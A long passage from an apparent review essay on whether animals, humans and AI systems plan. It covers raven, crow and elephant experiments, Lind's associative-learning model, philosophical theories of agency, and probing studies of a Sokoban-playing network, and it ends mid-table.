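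Osvath and Persson then repeated the task with two chimpanzees and two orangutans, which managed the delayed exchange. This weakens the case that apes lack the ability, but it also means that the earlier failure may have had an ordinary cause, such as how the experimenters offered the objects. Because that failure did not recur, it is weak evidence against learned value.

### A simulated raven with no foresight

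Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, turned the objection into a computer model and used it to simulate the ape and raven experiments. The model stores two kinds of value. The first, v, is the value of taking a particular action in a particular situation, much like the stored values in model-free control. The second, w, is the value of encountering an object or situation.

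The second number allows things that are not food to become rewarding. A rabbit that has often heard a click just before food will learn to do things that produce only the click. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement. Whenever an act leads from one situation to the next, the model updates both numbers:

new v = old v + α(u + w of next situation − old v)

new w = old w + α(u + w of next situation − old w)

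Here u is the inborn value of the next situation, which is high for food and zero for a stone or a box, and α is the learning rate. The model chooses each available act with a probability proportional to e raised to the power βv, where β controls how strongly the model favours the act with the highest v.

Lind set α to 0.2, β to 1, the value of the good food to 6 and the starting value of every act to 1. This example assumes that w starts at zero and leaves out the small amount the model subtracts for effort. On the first training trial, the simulated raven takes the stone, reaches the box and uses the stone to get food, which raises the box's w from 0 to 1.2. On the second trial, taking the stone leads to a box now worth 1.2, so some of that value passes back to the stone.

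After eight such trials, the value of taking the stone has reached about 3.1, while five unrewarded trials with the useless objects have lowered their value to about 0.3. Given a choice between the stone and three useless objects, the model takes the stone about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a random choice. The test has not yet begun, and the model contains no information about what will happen after the delay.

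The length of the delay hardly affects the model's choices, because the model keeps its learned values indefinitely. Lind considers this realistic, since a raven that has learned to trade tokens doesn't forget how by the next day. The 17 hours between a raven's choosing an item and using it therefore do not show that the raven planned that far ahead.

### How well the model matched the animals

Lind simulated 500 subjects for each experiment with the same settings throughout. The model mostly chose the useful objects, and it did better on the ravens' tasks than on the apes'. The ravens had received more training and had learned that the other objects were useless. In the raven experiments, the model's success dipped when a small piece of food was on the tray and became almost perfect when there was no delay. Lind attributes the near-perfect result to every correct choice leading straight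 to food. A version of the model without w failed badly. Taking a stone never produces food immediately, so this version learned to take the small piece of food instead.

The simulations matched the animals' behaviour less closely in some tests. The real ravens did better with the stone than the simulated ones, which Lind attributes to their long experience with people and objects. With bottle caps, the food on the tray tempted the real birds more than the model predicted. The fit was worst for the control in which apes had nothing to use the tool on. They brought it back in 2 of 16 trials, fewer than in the simulation. Lind suggests that the link between carrying the tool and getting food may have been too unclear for them to learn, and calls the result difficult to interpret.

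The poor fit matters because this control was Mulcahy and Call's main evidence against an explanation by reward. But the result comes from very few animals, two of which never attempted the problem. Lind also assumed some abilities, such as holding on to an object and moving between rooms. The simulations therefore do more to explain why an animal picks the right object than why it keeps the object overnight and brings it back.

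Lind cautiously concludes that one can't rule out learning as a complete explanation, and the simulations support this. They don't show that the ravens learned in this way rather than planned, because Lind compared the model only with a simpler learning model and never with one that looks ahead. *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (Osvath and Kabadayi, 2018) defines flexible planning as making decisions about a future the animal can't currently perceive, in an area for which it has no predisposition. This definition is too loose, because Lind's model meets it without representing the future at all.

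Lind also finds it odd that researchers dismiss associative learning in animals when it has produced programs that play video games at a human level and beat masters at Go, chess and shogi. The comparison works for the video games, where a program can play well from learned values alone, but less well for the board games, because the Go program Lind cites also searched possible continuations before it moved. Such programs also trained on millions of games, while the apes had a few dozen trials. Still, the programs are a good reason not to assume that learned values can produce only crude behaviour.

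### Crows that must choose between useful tools

An experimenter can meet the objection about value by offering several objects that have all earned food and varying which one the animal will need. Boeckle and colleagues did this with New Caledonian crows in a preregistered experiment. Their team included Taylor and Suddendorf, who had criticised the raven experiments, and Nicola Clayton, who had worked on the scrub-jays.

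The crows first learned to use three tools, each with its own apparatus: a stick for a tube, a stone for a platform and a hook for a dispenser. They then learned a routine in which a crow looked for one minute at the tube with meat inside, then moved to the compartment next door. Five minutes later it could choose one of five objects on a tray: the three tools, a ball or a small piece of apple. Ten minutes after that, it could return to the tube. On some trials the researchers put apple in the tube and meat on the tray, so the best choice was to ignore the tools and eat the meat.

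In the test, the crows saw the platform on half the trials, when they needed the stone, and the dispenser on the other half, when they needed the hook. They had never gone through the routine with either apparatus. If they had chosen by past reward, they should have taken the stick, which had earned the most food during the routine.

Of the nine crows that began training, four reached the test. One chose correctly in nine of its ten trials, two chose correctly in seven, and one in three. A crow choosing at random from the five objects would get seven or more right in fewer than one in a thousand ten-trial tests. The crows may have learned to ignore the ball and the apple, but a crow guessing among the three tools would still get seven or more right only about 2 per cent of the time.

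Lind's model, as it stands, can't explain this result. The tray looked the same whichever apparatus the crow had seen, so the model would give the stone and the hook one fixed value each and could not switch between them according to the apparatus. The experiment therefore answers the objection that the crows just took the most valuable object.

Boeckle and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't rule out every form of association. The crows already knew which tool went with which apparatus. Seeing the platform might have reminded them of the stone, and if that memory lasted five minutes, it could have made the stone more attractive than the hook. Like the practised rat in the two-step task, a crow could then choose well without representing what would happen next.

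Boeckle and colleagues suggest a useful control, in which the experimenter shows the crow the apparatus and then removes or destroys it in front of the crow. If the crow expects to use the stone, it should now take the apple, but if it takes the stone because the platform reminded it of stones, it should still take the stone.

### Preparing for more than one future

People also prepare for several outcomes when they don't know which will occur. Redshaw and Suddendorf tested this by dropping a reward into a tube that forks into two exits. Four-year-old children covered both exits at once and kept doing so. Two-year-olds and great apes covered only one exit, trying to guess where the reward would come out. Later experiments with apes and other primates gave mixed results.

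Hope, Dittakul and colleagues (2025), in *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?*, gave the task to 12 elephants, which can cover both exits by curving the trunk beneath them. Eight did so at least once, but only one, a female called Nammei, did so with any regularity. She first covered both exits after 205 trials. After that, she covered both in 46 per cent of the trials she faced alone, and caught the food in 61.5 per cent of them. An elephant that covers only one exit catches the food about half the time.

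Nammei's late start suggests that the elephant found the method through practice rather than by thinking about the two exits. The other elephants' failure is harder to interpret, because covering one exit still earns food on half the trials and the curved trunk is awkward for catching it. In *Why might animals remember?*, Boyle and Brown (2024) warn about such results. Gibbons did badly at pulling in food with a stick that lay on the ground, and looked less capable than other apes. But their hands are poorly shaped for picking things up off the ground, and they did as well as the other apes when the objects were at shoulder height.

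Recent reviewers disagree mainly about how confident to be. Zentall finds some evidence that animals plan for the future. Davies and Clayton call the evidence highly controversial and say the strongest of it comes from the crow family, though Clayton helped produce much of that evidence. They also say the ape experiments did not adequately control for association. The jay and crow results seem to make a strict Bischof-Köhler hypothesis unlikely, while the ape and raven results with a single useful object seem to add little.

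### Telling foresight from learned value

The length of the delay and the animal's self-control are poor guides to whether it is planning, since Lind's model can reproduce both. A better test changes whether an object will be useful after the animal has learned what it is for, but before the animal has any new experience with it. For example, the experimenter could destroy the apparatus that a raven operates with a stone, or put the raven off the food it releases (outcome devaluation), and then offer the raven the stone. In Lind's model, the value of taking the stone would at first stay at 3.1 in both cases. Lind recommends running such tests without reward, as experimenters do with rats and levers.

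The alternatives should also have equally good histories of reward, as the crows' three tools nearly did, and the right choice should depend on facts that the subject learned separately and has never been rewarded for combining. In a test of the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, the subject must also not feel the future need when it chooses. The breakfast experiment met most of these conditions, but only in a task that jays evolved to perform. No experiment described here met them all with a task that was new to the species.

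## What philosophers say human deliberation adds

Many philosophers would say that a crow is planning if it takes a stone because it expects to return to the platform. But nothing in its behaviour suggests that it asks, as a person can, whether wanting the meat is a good reason to go back. Donald Davidson, Harry Frankfurt and Christine Korsgaard each argued that roughly this capacity makes humans different in kind, though Davidson was writing about thought, Frankfurt about what makes someone a person, and Korsgaard about reasons.

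Infants, other animals and adults who act without thinking are the obvious test cases. If an argument implies that a talkative two-year-old has no beliefs, or that an adult who drives home out of habit isn't acting, one of its premises is probably too strong.

### Davidson on belief and language

Philosophers group beliefs, desires and intentions together as propositional attitudes. Each is an attitude to something that could be true or false, such as the hope that a shop is open. In his 1982 paper *Rational Animals*, Davidson argued that only creatures with a language have any. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, and Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, reconstruct the argument in much the same way:

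1. A creature with any propositional attitude has beliefs.
2. A creature with beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature with the concept of belief has a language.
4. Therefore, a creature with any propositional attitude has a language.

Davidson accepted what this implies about infants. In the paper's summary, reproduced on PhilArchive, he says that neither a week-old infant nor a snail is rational, though the infant will probably become so.

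Davidson held that a creature can't believe anything unless it has the concept of belief. He defended this premise by appealing to surprise. Someone who believes there is a coin in her pocket is surprised to find the pocket empty, and Davidson thought that her surprise involves recognising that her earlier belief was false.

Davidson explained why the concept of belief requires language using the idea of triangulation, in which two creatures respond to the same object and to each other. *Donald Davidson*, a set of university teaching notes, illustrates this with two monkeys that scream at lions. In poor light, one monkey reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle, and the other witnesses the mistake. A lone monkey could make the same mistake and suffer for it, but in Davidson's view it could never come to think of it as a mistake.

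Roskies replies that nothing in this story requires words, since the monkeys could compare their responses through their actions. A monkey also can't learn from its companion's reactions unless it already treats the companion as part of the outside world, so the idea of an outside world can't come from triangulation.

Her main objection is that "the concept of belief" can mean several things. On a demanding reading, a child has the concept only if she understands that other people can have false beliefs. In the usual test, a child watches someone put an object away and leave. The child then sees the object moved and has to predict where the person will look for it. Many psychologists think children can't do this until about four. Yet children of two and three say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it is hard to deny that they have beliefs. Other psychologists, using tests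 that do not depend on speech, think that infants understand false belief before they can talk. If they are right, the concept does not require language, and Davidson's argument fails on this view too.

On a less demanding reading, having the concept means only grasping that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Roskies cites a 1992 experiment by Karen Wynn, who showed infants as young as five months a toy, put it behind a screen, and then added a second toy. When the screen dropped, the infants looked longer if there was one toy than if there were two. Monkeys also look longer at unexpected results. If surprise is enough to show that a creature has the concept, then creatures without language have it.

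Longer looking is weaker evidence than Roskies suggests. It indicates that the infant's brain registered a mismatch between what she expected and what she saw, but this could happen without her thinking that she had been wrong. A model-free learner also registers a mismatch whenever a reward is smaller than its stored value, and nobody credits it with a concept of belief. Davidson's defenders can therefore insist that real surprise takes more, but they then have to explain why an infant would need such sophistication just to believe that two toys are behind a screen. Roskies concludes that Davidson's argument seems convincing because people read the phrase in the easy sense when asking whether belief requires it, and in the demanding sense when asking whether it requires language.

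Davidson also borrowed Norman Malcolm's example of a dog that chases a cat up a tree. If the tree is a maple, nothing seems to determine whether the dog thinks that the cat went up the tree or up the maple. This is a good reason to doubt that an English sentence captures the dog's thought exactly. It does not show that the dog has no thought, unless every thought must have perfectly definite content and only language can provide it.

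Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, reads Davidson as making a weaker claim, that nobody could ever confirm that a creature without language thinks. *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (Stich, 1979) treats the dispute as one about whether the concept of belief properly applies to animals, which more facts about animal psychology would not settle. Neither position supports a difference in kind between human and animal minds. *Animal Belief* (2000) defends Davidson's conclusion but finds his argument inadequate. It proposes that a believer must be able to distinguish a change in its beliefs from a change in the world, and that this requires language. The two-year-old who says she wants her toy monkey remains a difficult case for this view, because she shows little sign of keeping track of her own changes of mind.

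Davidson's argument allows for adults who act without deliberating, because it requires believers to have a language but not to talk themselves through what they do. In a later essay, *Problems in the Explanation of Action*, he accepted that people do not consciously deliberate before most of their actions, and that they usually come to have intentions without forming them.

### Frankfurt on wanting to want

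In a 1971 paper, Frankfurt proposed that people differ from other creatures in the structure of their desires. He compared two drug addicts. One craves the drug but wants the craving to lose, and he feels defeated each time he gives in. The other craves the drug just as much and has no preference about whether the craving wins. Frankfurt's term for a creature like the indifferent addict is a "wanton". His argument goes roughly as follows:

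1. A person cares which of their desires moves them to act.
2. To care about this is to have a second-order volition, which is a desire for a particular desire to be the effective one.
3. Non-human animals and young children have desires but no second-order volitions.
4. Therefore, non-human animals and young children are not persons.

Someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it, in which case they have a second-order desire but not a second-order volition. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* recounts Frankfurt's example of a psychologist who treats addicts and wants to know what it is like to crave the drug. She wants to have the craving but doesn't want it to make her take the drug.

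Frankfurt's distinction has little to do with skill at planning. According to notes from Pomona College, wantons can be rational, and they include some human adults as well as all non-human animals. An animal could plan a week ahead and still be a wanton if it never cared which of its desires it acted on. One objection, found in notes from MIT, is that the definition seems stipulative, because most people would say that an adult with no second-order volitions was still a person. The objection is reasonable if Frankfurt was describing how people use the word "person", but weaker if he was picking out a capacity that matters for free will.

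The claim about animals needs evidence that the usual experiments do not provide. When a raven leaves a piece of food and takes a stone, it may only want the later reward more than the food, or it may also want its appetite for the food not to prevail. It would make the same choice in either case. Hampton's monkeys responded to the quality of their own memory, which is a state of their minds, but this does not show whether they have preferences among their desires.

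Frankfurt's account can accommodate absent-minded lapses. Someone who has given up smoking but reaches for a cigarette without thinking still wants not to act on the craving. The philosopher Gary Watson raised a more serious worry in 1975, that a second-order desire is just another desire. If an addict wants the drug and also wants not to want it, Frankfurt has to explain why the second desire is more truly the addict's own than the craving is.

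### Korsgaard on stepping back

Korsgaard's argument offers an answer to Watson, since it gives the deciding role to reasons. Someone reads an insulting email and feels an urge to send a furious reply. She notices the urge and wonders whether the insult is really a reason to reply. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard treats the ability to do this as the source of a problem that only humans face:

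1. Humans are aware of their own desires and impulses as desires and impulses.
2. Someone who is aware of an impulse in this way can ask whether to act on it.
3. The strength of the impulse cannot answer that question, so she needs a reason.
4. Other animals are aware of what they want or fear, but not of the wanting or fearing as something they could assess.
5. Therefore, only humans have to find reasons for what they do.

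The third premise is hard to reject, because a person who asks whether she should send the email learns nothing useful from being told that she badly wants to. The fourth is a claim about animal psychology. Hampton's monkeys come closest to a counterexample, but at most they were assessing what they knew, not what they wanted.

Korsgaard holds that animals are agents, and that their instincts determine which situations call for which responses. Her conclusion also allows that a hungry baby acts, though the baby can't yet ask whether hunger is a good reason to cry.

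Adults pose a difficulty for Korsgaard because they usually do some things without considering their reasons. Arruda and Povinelli (2015), in *Chimps as secret agents*, give the examples of stirring soup, stroking a familiar dog and reading a sentence. Korsgaard can reply that an adult could stop and ask why she is stirring the soup, even if she never does. Korsgaard needs some such reply, because reflecting is itself an act, and a person who had to reflect before every act could never begin. Arruda and Povinelli cite the philosopher Peter Railton, who argues that even the most carefully considered action depends on unpremeditated action.

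The reply limits what Korsgaard's argument shows. If an adult and a chimpanzee both act without reflecting, they differ in what the adult could have done, but perhaps not in the process that produced the act. The argument then supports a difference in standing, since only the adult can answer for what she did, but it doesn't show that the two controlled their movements in different ways.

### Bratman on plans that bind

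Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) has more to do with the future than these arguments do, because it explains what happens after someone has decided what to do. Bratman thought earlier philosophers had focused too much on intentions in the moment of acting and had tried to reduce intentions to beliefs and desires. He argued that an intention for the future is a commitment, with a role in later thinking that no belief or desire has.

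Suppose a teacher is choosing in March between Lisbon and Porto for a week in June. She predicts that she would enjoy both equally. She picks Lisbon and books a flight that she can change for a small fee. The booking affects her thinking over the next three months in several ways.

She has chosen a city, so she stops comparing alternatives and starts thinking about how to get to the airport and where to stay. Her plan is also partial. In March it includes a flight and a week, and she can add the hotel and the tram routes when she knows more. A complete plan would take far too long to make and would soon be out of date.

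Once she intends to go to Lisbon, she does not readily reconsider. If a colleague praises Porto in April, she might rate it slightly higher, but she does not need to repeat the comparison. But she should reconsider if she breaks a leg or the airline goes bankrupt, and someone who would go to Lisbon whatever happened would be stubborn.

Her intention also gives her problems to solve. Her passport expires in May, and she knows she can't travel unless she renews it. Because she intends to go, she has to plan to renew it or give up the trip, whereas if she merely liked the idea of Lisbon, she could let it expire without any inconsistency. The intention also rules out options that conflict with it, so she turns down an invitation to a wedding that week without weighing it against every other possible use of her time.

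Philosophers have tried to state exactly when the demand for means applies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a person is incoherent if she intends an end, believes she will achieve it only if she now intends some means, but doesn't intend that means. The word "now" allows for intentions that can be formed later. A new doctoral student who intends to get a degree need not yet intend to submit the final paperwork, because she can trust herself to form that intention when the time comes. In the same way, the teacher can leave the passport until April, as long as she doesn't believe she has to decide about it in March.

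The encyclopedia's example of a dentist shows why an intention is more than a predicted result. A dentist who intends to pull out a tooth predicts both the extraction and the pain it will cause, but she is committed only to the extraction. She would be irrational if she didn't intend to use her instruments, but she need not intend the pain. If the patient unexpectedly felt nothing, she would have no reason to make it hurt.

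A system that only predicts and compares outcomes could still imitate some of the teacher's behaviour. Suppose it gives each city a value of 10 in March and chooses Lisbon at random. In April its value for Porto rises to 10.5, so it switches, and it switches back as soon as Lisbon looks better. If it subtracts 1 from Porto's value for having to change the flight, it will stay with Lisbon until Porto is worth more than 11. This makes the system fairly stable, but it has to repeat the calculation each time to learn that it should stay, while the teacher saves time by not reconsidering. Her friend in Lisbon can also take a day off work to meet her, because the friend knows she has decided to come. And if she forgets her passport, she has failed to carry out her decision, whereas the predicting system only needs to recalculate from its new position.

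*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract, criticises Bratman from the perspective of reinforcement learning. It defines planning as using a model of the environment to simulate the outcomes of future decisions. On this definition, planning is a way of deliberating, so Bratman would be wrong to say that people form an intention, stop deliberating and only then begin to plan. He would also be wrong to separate the choice of ends from the choice of means, because the value of an end depends on the steps that lead to it.

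The point about means and ends is partly right. The teacher would not have chosen Lisbon without assuming she could get there somehow. But this definition covers what happens while she is deciding, and Bratman's theory is mostly about what changes afterwards. The abstract relies on multi-stage choice tasks, such as the two-step task, in which a player starts afresh each round and has no decision to keep. It also mentions that reinforcement learning programs can treat a series of small movements as a single option. A program that carried out such an option until something important went wrong, and looked for any missing means along the way, would have much of what Bratman describes. His theory specifies a role for intentions, and a state in any kind of brain or program might fill it.

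Whether any animal has intentions in this sense is still largely untested. An ape that brings back a tool the next day may be keeping to a decision, but the tool experiments weren't designed to test this. A better test would check whether an animal that has chosen a course ignores small improvements in the alternatives, looks for a missing tool, and gives up when the goal becomes impossible. Infants show no sign of planning months ahead, but Bratman doesn't deny that they act, because he treats planning as an addition to simpler, purposive agency. Planning is also most useful to adults when they aren't reflecting. On the morning of the flight, the teacher gets up at five and catches the bus without asking herself why.

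### Acting without considering reasons

Frankfurt denied that animals are persons, but he also gave one of the best-known arguments that they are agents. In a 1978 paper, he compared a spider walking along the ground with a spider whose legs move in the same way because a boy is pulling strings tied to them. Only the first spider moves its own legs. The slides for *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* quote his claim that this contrast is the same as the one between a person who acts and a person to whom something happens. If spiders have no intentions, intentions cannot be what makes a movement an action, in spiders or in people.

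The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of action describes a spider's walking as a low-level kind of doing, in which the spider directly controls its legs and the movements have a purpose for it. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* objects that nobody has shown that spiders lack intentions. The objection is reasonable, since *Portia* spiders take detours when hunting, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to confine agency to humans, because a spider with intentions would be an even stronger counterexample.

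Tyler Burge went further in *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009), arguing that action begins with coordinated behaviour by a whole organism, such as eating or moving about, and requires neither reasons nor any representation of a goal. On this view, a single-celled paramecium that swims by beating its hair-like cilia is a primitive agent, but an animal's digestion is not action because it involves only part of the animal. Burge's account of where action begins is plausible, but it leaves almost every question about planning open because even a paramecium meets its standard.

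Helen Steward takes a more demanding view, describing animals as settlers of what happens. She argues that when a cat turns left, nothing had settled beforehand that its body would go left, and the cat settled it by turning. Her view requires an agent to have some kind of point of view and simple mental states, but not language or reflection. It also requires that the past and the laws of nature do not already determine the movement. Many philosophers reject this last requirement because they think an animal can control its movements even if earlier causes determine them. The requirement applies equally to humans, so it can't be used to distinguish them from cats.

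Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, avoids the dispute about determinism by focusing on control. An agent has control if its behaviour repeatedly and flexibly matches its plans across a suitable range of circumstances. Control comes in degrees, and a tennis player who can repeatedly hit the same small area of the court has more of it than a beginner. But control alone isn't enough for agency, because the early visual system also controls its own processing and is not an agent. Shepherd therefore requires that the guiding states belong to the whole agent, and he relies on an intuitive sense of which states do, which is fairly clear for a tennis player but much less so for a spider.

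Arruda and Povinelli try to credit chimpanzees with something closer to reasons. They think many philosophers inconsistently hold that acting for reasons is the hallmark of agency and that chimpanzees are agents although they can't act for reasons. To resolve this, they distinguish between having a reason and considering it.

Arruda and Povinelli describe John, who is baking a cake and needs flour from a high shelf. He compares a broken fly swatter with a long cane, decides that the swatter won't exert the right force, and hooks the flour down with the cane. If he recognises why he is doing this, his action is reason-considered. Jumping at a loud noise is reason-devoid. Reason-directed actions fall between these. A belief and a desire, or states that work like them, guide such an action, but the agent doesn't think of them as reasons. The main example is driving home and later being unable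 to reconstruct how one did it. Arruda and Povinelli suspect that even John probably reaches for the cane without much thought, and that most everyday actions are reason-directed or mixed.

Arruda and Povinelli look for three abilities in chimpanzees: preferring some ends to others, keeping track of relevant facts, and directing the body towards an end. They give the example of a chimpanzee named Megan, who learned to lift a 7-kilogram box onto a platform for a slice of banana. After four trials, the experimenters replaced the box with one that looked identical but weighed only 1.5 kilograms, and measured how high she lifted it. If she expected the old weight, she should lift the light box too high at first. Arruda and Povinelli use the case to show that an animal can act on a mistaken expectation while still acting for a goal.

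The distinction is useful, but the examples are weak evidence for it. People lift an empty milk carton too high when they expect it to be full, but this may be only an automatic adjustment of force. Driving home is also ambiguous. Arruda and Povinelli point out that such drivers still stop at red lights and avoid pedestrians, so they are not just repeating fixed movements. But a driver who has moved house and ends up outside the old one has probably acted out of habit, even if he stopped at every light. Arruda and Povinelli exclude conditioned responses from reason-directed action, so they need a way to tell the two apart. Outcome devaluation and contingency degradation would be better tests than watching how smoothly someone drives.

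### Several steps instead of one gap

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and *Kinds of Minds* (1996), Daniel Dennett replaces the single line between animals and humans with four kinds of creature, which differ in where bad options are eliminated.

Darwinian creatures have inborn responses, and they die if those responses are bad. Skinnerian creatures, which Dennett named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, try different acts and repeat the ones that bring rewards. They can improve within a lifetime, unless an early mistake kills them. Popperian creatures, named after Karl Popper, test possible acts against an inner model of the world before trying them. Popper observed that this allows our hypotheses to die in our place. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also use thinking tools made by others, above all words, so they can draw on other people's discoveries.

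The simulated raven in Lind's model is Skinnerian. A rat that predicts what a lever will produce is Popperian, and Dennett thought many animals were Popperian to some extent. The scheme is better for classifying abilities than species, because one person can blink at a puff of air, press a light switch from habit, picture a route and follow a recipe. Creatures at the same step can also differ in degree. One Popperian creature can use its model more often than another, or have a more detailed model.

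Michael Tomasello's *The Evolution of Agency* (2022) describes four kinds of agent in the order he thinks they evolved. Goal-directed agents, which he associates with early vertebrates, pursue goals and can stop one act in favour of another. Intentional agents, which he traces to early mammals, can also imagine possible actions and choose among them before acting. Rational agents, which he traces to the ancestors of great apes, can monitor and adjust their own decision-making. Humans are socially normative agents, who form goals together and hold one another to shared standards.

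In a 2025 summary of the approach, *Agency and Intentionality*, Tomasello describes all agents as feedback control systems that pursue goals, choose how to pursue them in the current situation and check whether what they are doing works. Types of agent differ in how they regulate themselves. He thinks humans evolved to form joint and collective agencies, and that these gave rise to the cultures in which people develop their most complex abilities.

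This is an attractive alternative to Davidson's and Korsgaard's views because it explains why reasons might matter so much to humans. Two people carrying a table have to agree on where it goes, and each can complain if the other lets go. The practice of giving reasons may have grown out of situations like this. The order of the steps is less certain, because it follows the human line of descent. This leaves unclear where New Caledonian crows belong, since they passed a harder test of planning than the apes did in the tool experiments. The ability to assess one's own decisions might also have developed separately from the ability to plan, and in a different order.

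### Whether reason is added or changes everything

Dennett and Tomasello both explain complex agents by building up from simpler ones, which suggests that a human has roughly what an ape has, plus something more. Matthew Boyle questioned this picture in his 2016 paper *Additive Theories of Rationality*. An additive theory holds that human perception and desire work much as they do in other animals, and that reason is a further capacity that monitors and regulates them. Boyle favours a transformative theory, which holds that the capacity to reason changes what human perception and desire are.

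On the additive view, a rat and a student reaching for food feel the same kind of hunger, but the student can also inspect hers and overrule it. On the transformative view, she feels a different kind of hunger from the rat's, because she experiences it as a possible reason to eat. She can connect it with a skipped breakfast, decide it can wait until after a lecture, and explain it to a friend.

Boyle argues that additive theories face two problems like those that troubled Descartes's division between mind and body. The first is about interaction. If desire is an independent animal force, reason can hold it back or let it through, but it is unclear how the desire could give the student a consideration she finds convincing. The second is about unity. If her reasoning self watches over an animal that feels hungry, she seems to have no basis for saying "I am hungry" instead of "it is hungry".

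An additive theorist has a fair answer to the worry about unity. The student's brain uses the hunger and the reasoning to control the same body, which may be enough to make both hers. *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* also argues that rational action presupposes a more basic power to move one's own body, which fits the additive picture if that power is the same in people and other animals. The interaction problem is harder to answer, though an animal might later become able to question a belief-like state that it already uses to choose an act.

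Infants are difficult for the transformative view. A newborn feels hunger long before she can consider a reason, and children acquire that ability gradually. It would be strange if their hunger became a different kind of state as they did. A defender can say that an infant is an immature rational creature, much as Davidson said of the week-old baby, but this describes what she will become and doesn't settle what her hunger is like now. But adults' desires do seem to change with what adults think about them. Someone fasting for religious reasons may experience hunger as part of what she has chosen to do. This would be hard to explain if reason were a separate monitor that left her appetite unchanged.

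Whether reason is an addition to the abilities people share with rats determines what "kind or degree" means. If it is, researchers can compare rats and people directly on those abilities, and find differences of degree in how far ahead they look or how quickly they form habits. The capacity to assess reasons would be a difference in kind, but it would affect only the acts in which people use it. A student who keeps pressing a key from habit would be doing the same kind of thing as a rat that keeps pressing a lever.

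If reason transforms the whole mind, the student's habit belongs to someone who can notice it, be embarrassed by it and decide to break it, so even her least thoughtful act differs in kind from the rat's. Similar results in devaluation tests or similar brain circuits wouldn't count against this, because Boyle's claim is about what the states are rather than how the brain produces them. This makes the transformative view very hard to test. The additive view is the better guide for experiments unless defenders of the transformative view can specify a behaviour or process that would differ if they were wrong. The transformative view may still be right about why people hold one another responsible for their habits.

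## What goes on inside AI systems when they seem to plan

Dennett's Popperian creatures test possible acts on an inner model before performing them. It is hard to find out whether a rat or a crow does this, because researchers can record activity in only a small part of its brain. In an artificial neural network, they can read and change any number, so they can look for a plan directly and see what happens when they interfere with it.

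In one sense, a trained network is a stimulus-response device. Numbers that describe the input pass through a fixed series of layers, each layer combines them using weights set during training, and the last layer gives the output. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model as a function that takes a piece of text and returns a probability distribution over possible responses.

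That definition doesn't specify how the network gets from input to output. The two programs that play noughts and crosses identically compute the same function, but one searches for its move and the other looks it up. Between its first and last layers, a network could represent the results of an act and choose the act on that basis. The act would then be more than a response to a stimulus.

Most systems also make many passes. A language model produces a word or part of a word, adds it to the text, and takes the longer text as its next input, so later passes can use the results of earlier ones. In a language model agent, the loop includes the outside world. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the ordinary code that runs this loop a "harness". Even if each pass were like a reflex, the loop could carry out a plan, much as a person can do long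 division through small, routine steps.

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that a system that spends the same time on every word can't be doing principled reasoning on its own. They have a point about single passes, because a network with a fixed number of layers can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row. But a system might be able to look a short way ahead within one pass and further ahead over many.

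### Planners that nobody programmed

In 2018 Jane Wang and colleagues trained a network on the two-step task by model-free reinforcement learning, which adjusted its weights according to reward and gave it no planning procedure. The network was recurrent, so it carried information from one step to the next. After training, its choices followed the model-based pattern even with its weights frozen. The pattern alone is weak evidence that the network was looking ahead, as it is for a well-practised rat.

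Guez, Mirza and colleagues used a harder test, the puzzle game Sokoban, in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). The player pushes four boxes around a small walled grid until each stands on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network they trained runs through three layers three times before each move and keeps a memory between moves. They didn't give it a model of the game or a search procedure.

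After a billion training steps, the network solved 99 per cent of levels it had not been trained on. Another network, with a built-in procedure for simulating sequences of moves, solved 84 per cent. But an ordinary network without memory solved 96 per cent, and an even simpler one solved 92 per cent, so a high score on these levels is poor evidence of planning.

The effect of extra time is better evidence of planning. Guez and colleagues made the network wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level, with the board unchanged. This raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 per cent, while a simpler recurrent network didn't improve. Extra time wouldn't help a fixed table of responses, because it would always give the same response to the same board.

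The network also seems to gain planning time by pacing. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that it sometimes paces before getting on with the puzzle, and that a smaller version of the network does too. Later work by some of the same researchers reports that the network's plan changes faster during these pauses. The pacing looks much like a rat's hesitation at a fork, but on its own it would be just as ambiguous.

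Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour, as the ability to cope with new situations, learn from little data and make good use of extra time. They asked whether a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly should be ruled out as a planner merely because of how it worked inside. This is a fair challenge to anyone who cares only about results, but those who claim that reacting and planning are different processes still need to know what the network computes.

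### The plan in the Sokoban network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a network of this type. They counted a system as a planner only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence.

The researchers used probes to find the plans. Probes are small classifiers trained to read one piece of information from a network's internal activity. For each square on the board, one probe predicted whether the player would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another did the same for the player's own steps. Both did far better than similar probes that saw only the board, so the network had already computed much of what they predicted. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed paths from boxes to targets. The predictions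 also became more accurate while the network waited, which suggests it was improving its plan.

Bush and colleagues then changed the network's plan. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. During play, they altered the network's activity so that it represented the squares on the short route as ones it would never use, and the start of the long route as the way it would go next. They counted an attempt as successful only if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made changes of similar size using probes with random weights.

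| Route changed | Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Player's path | Trained probes | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Player's path | Random probes | 34% | 30% | 28% |
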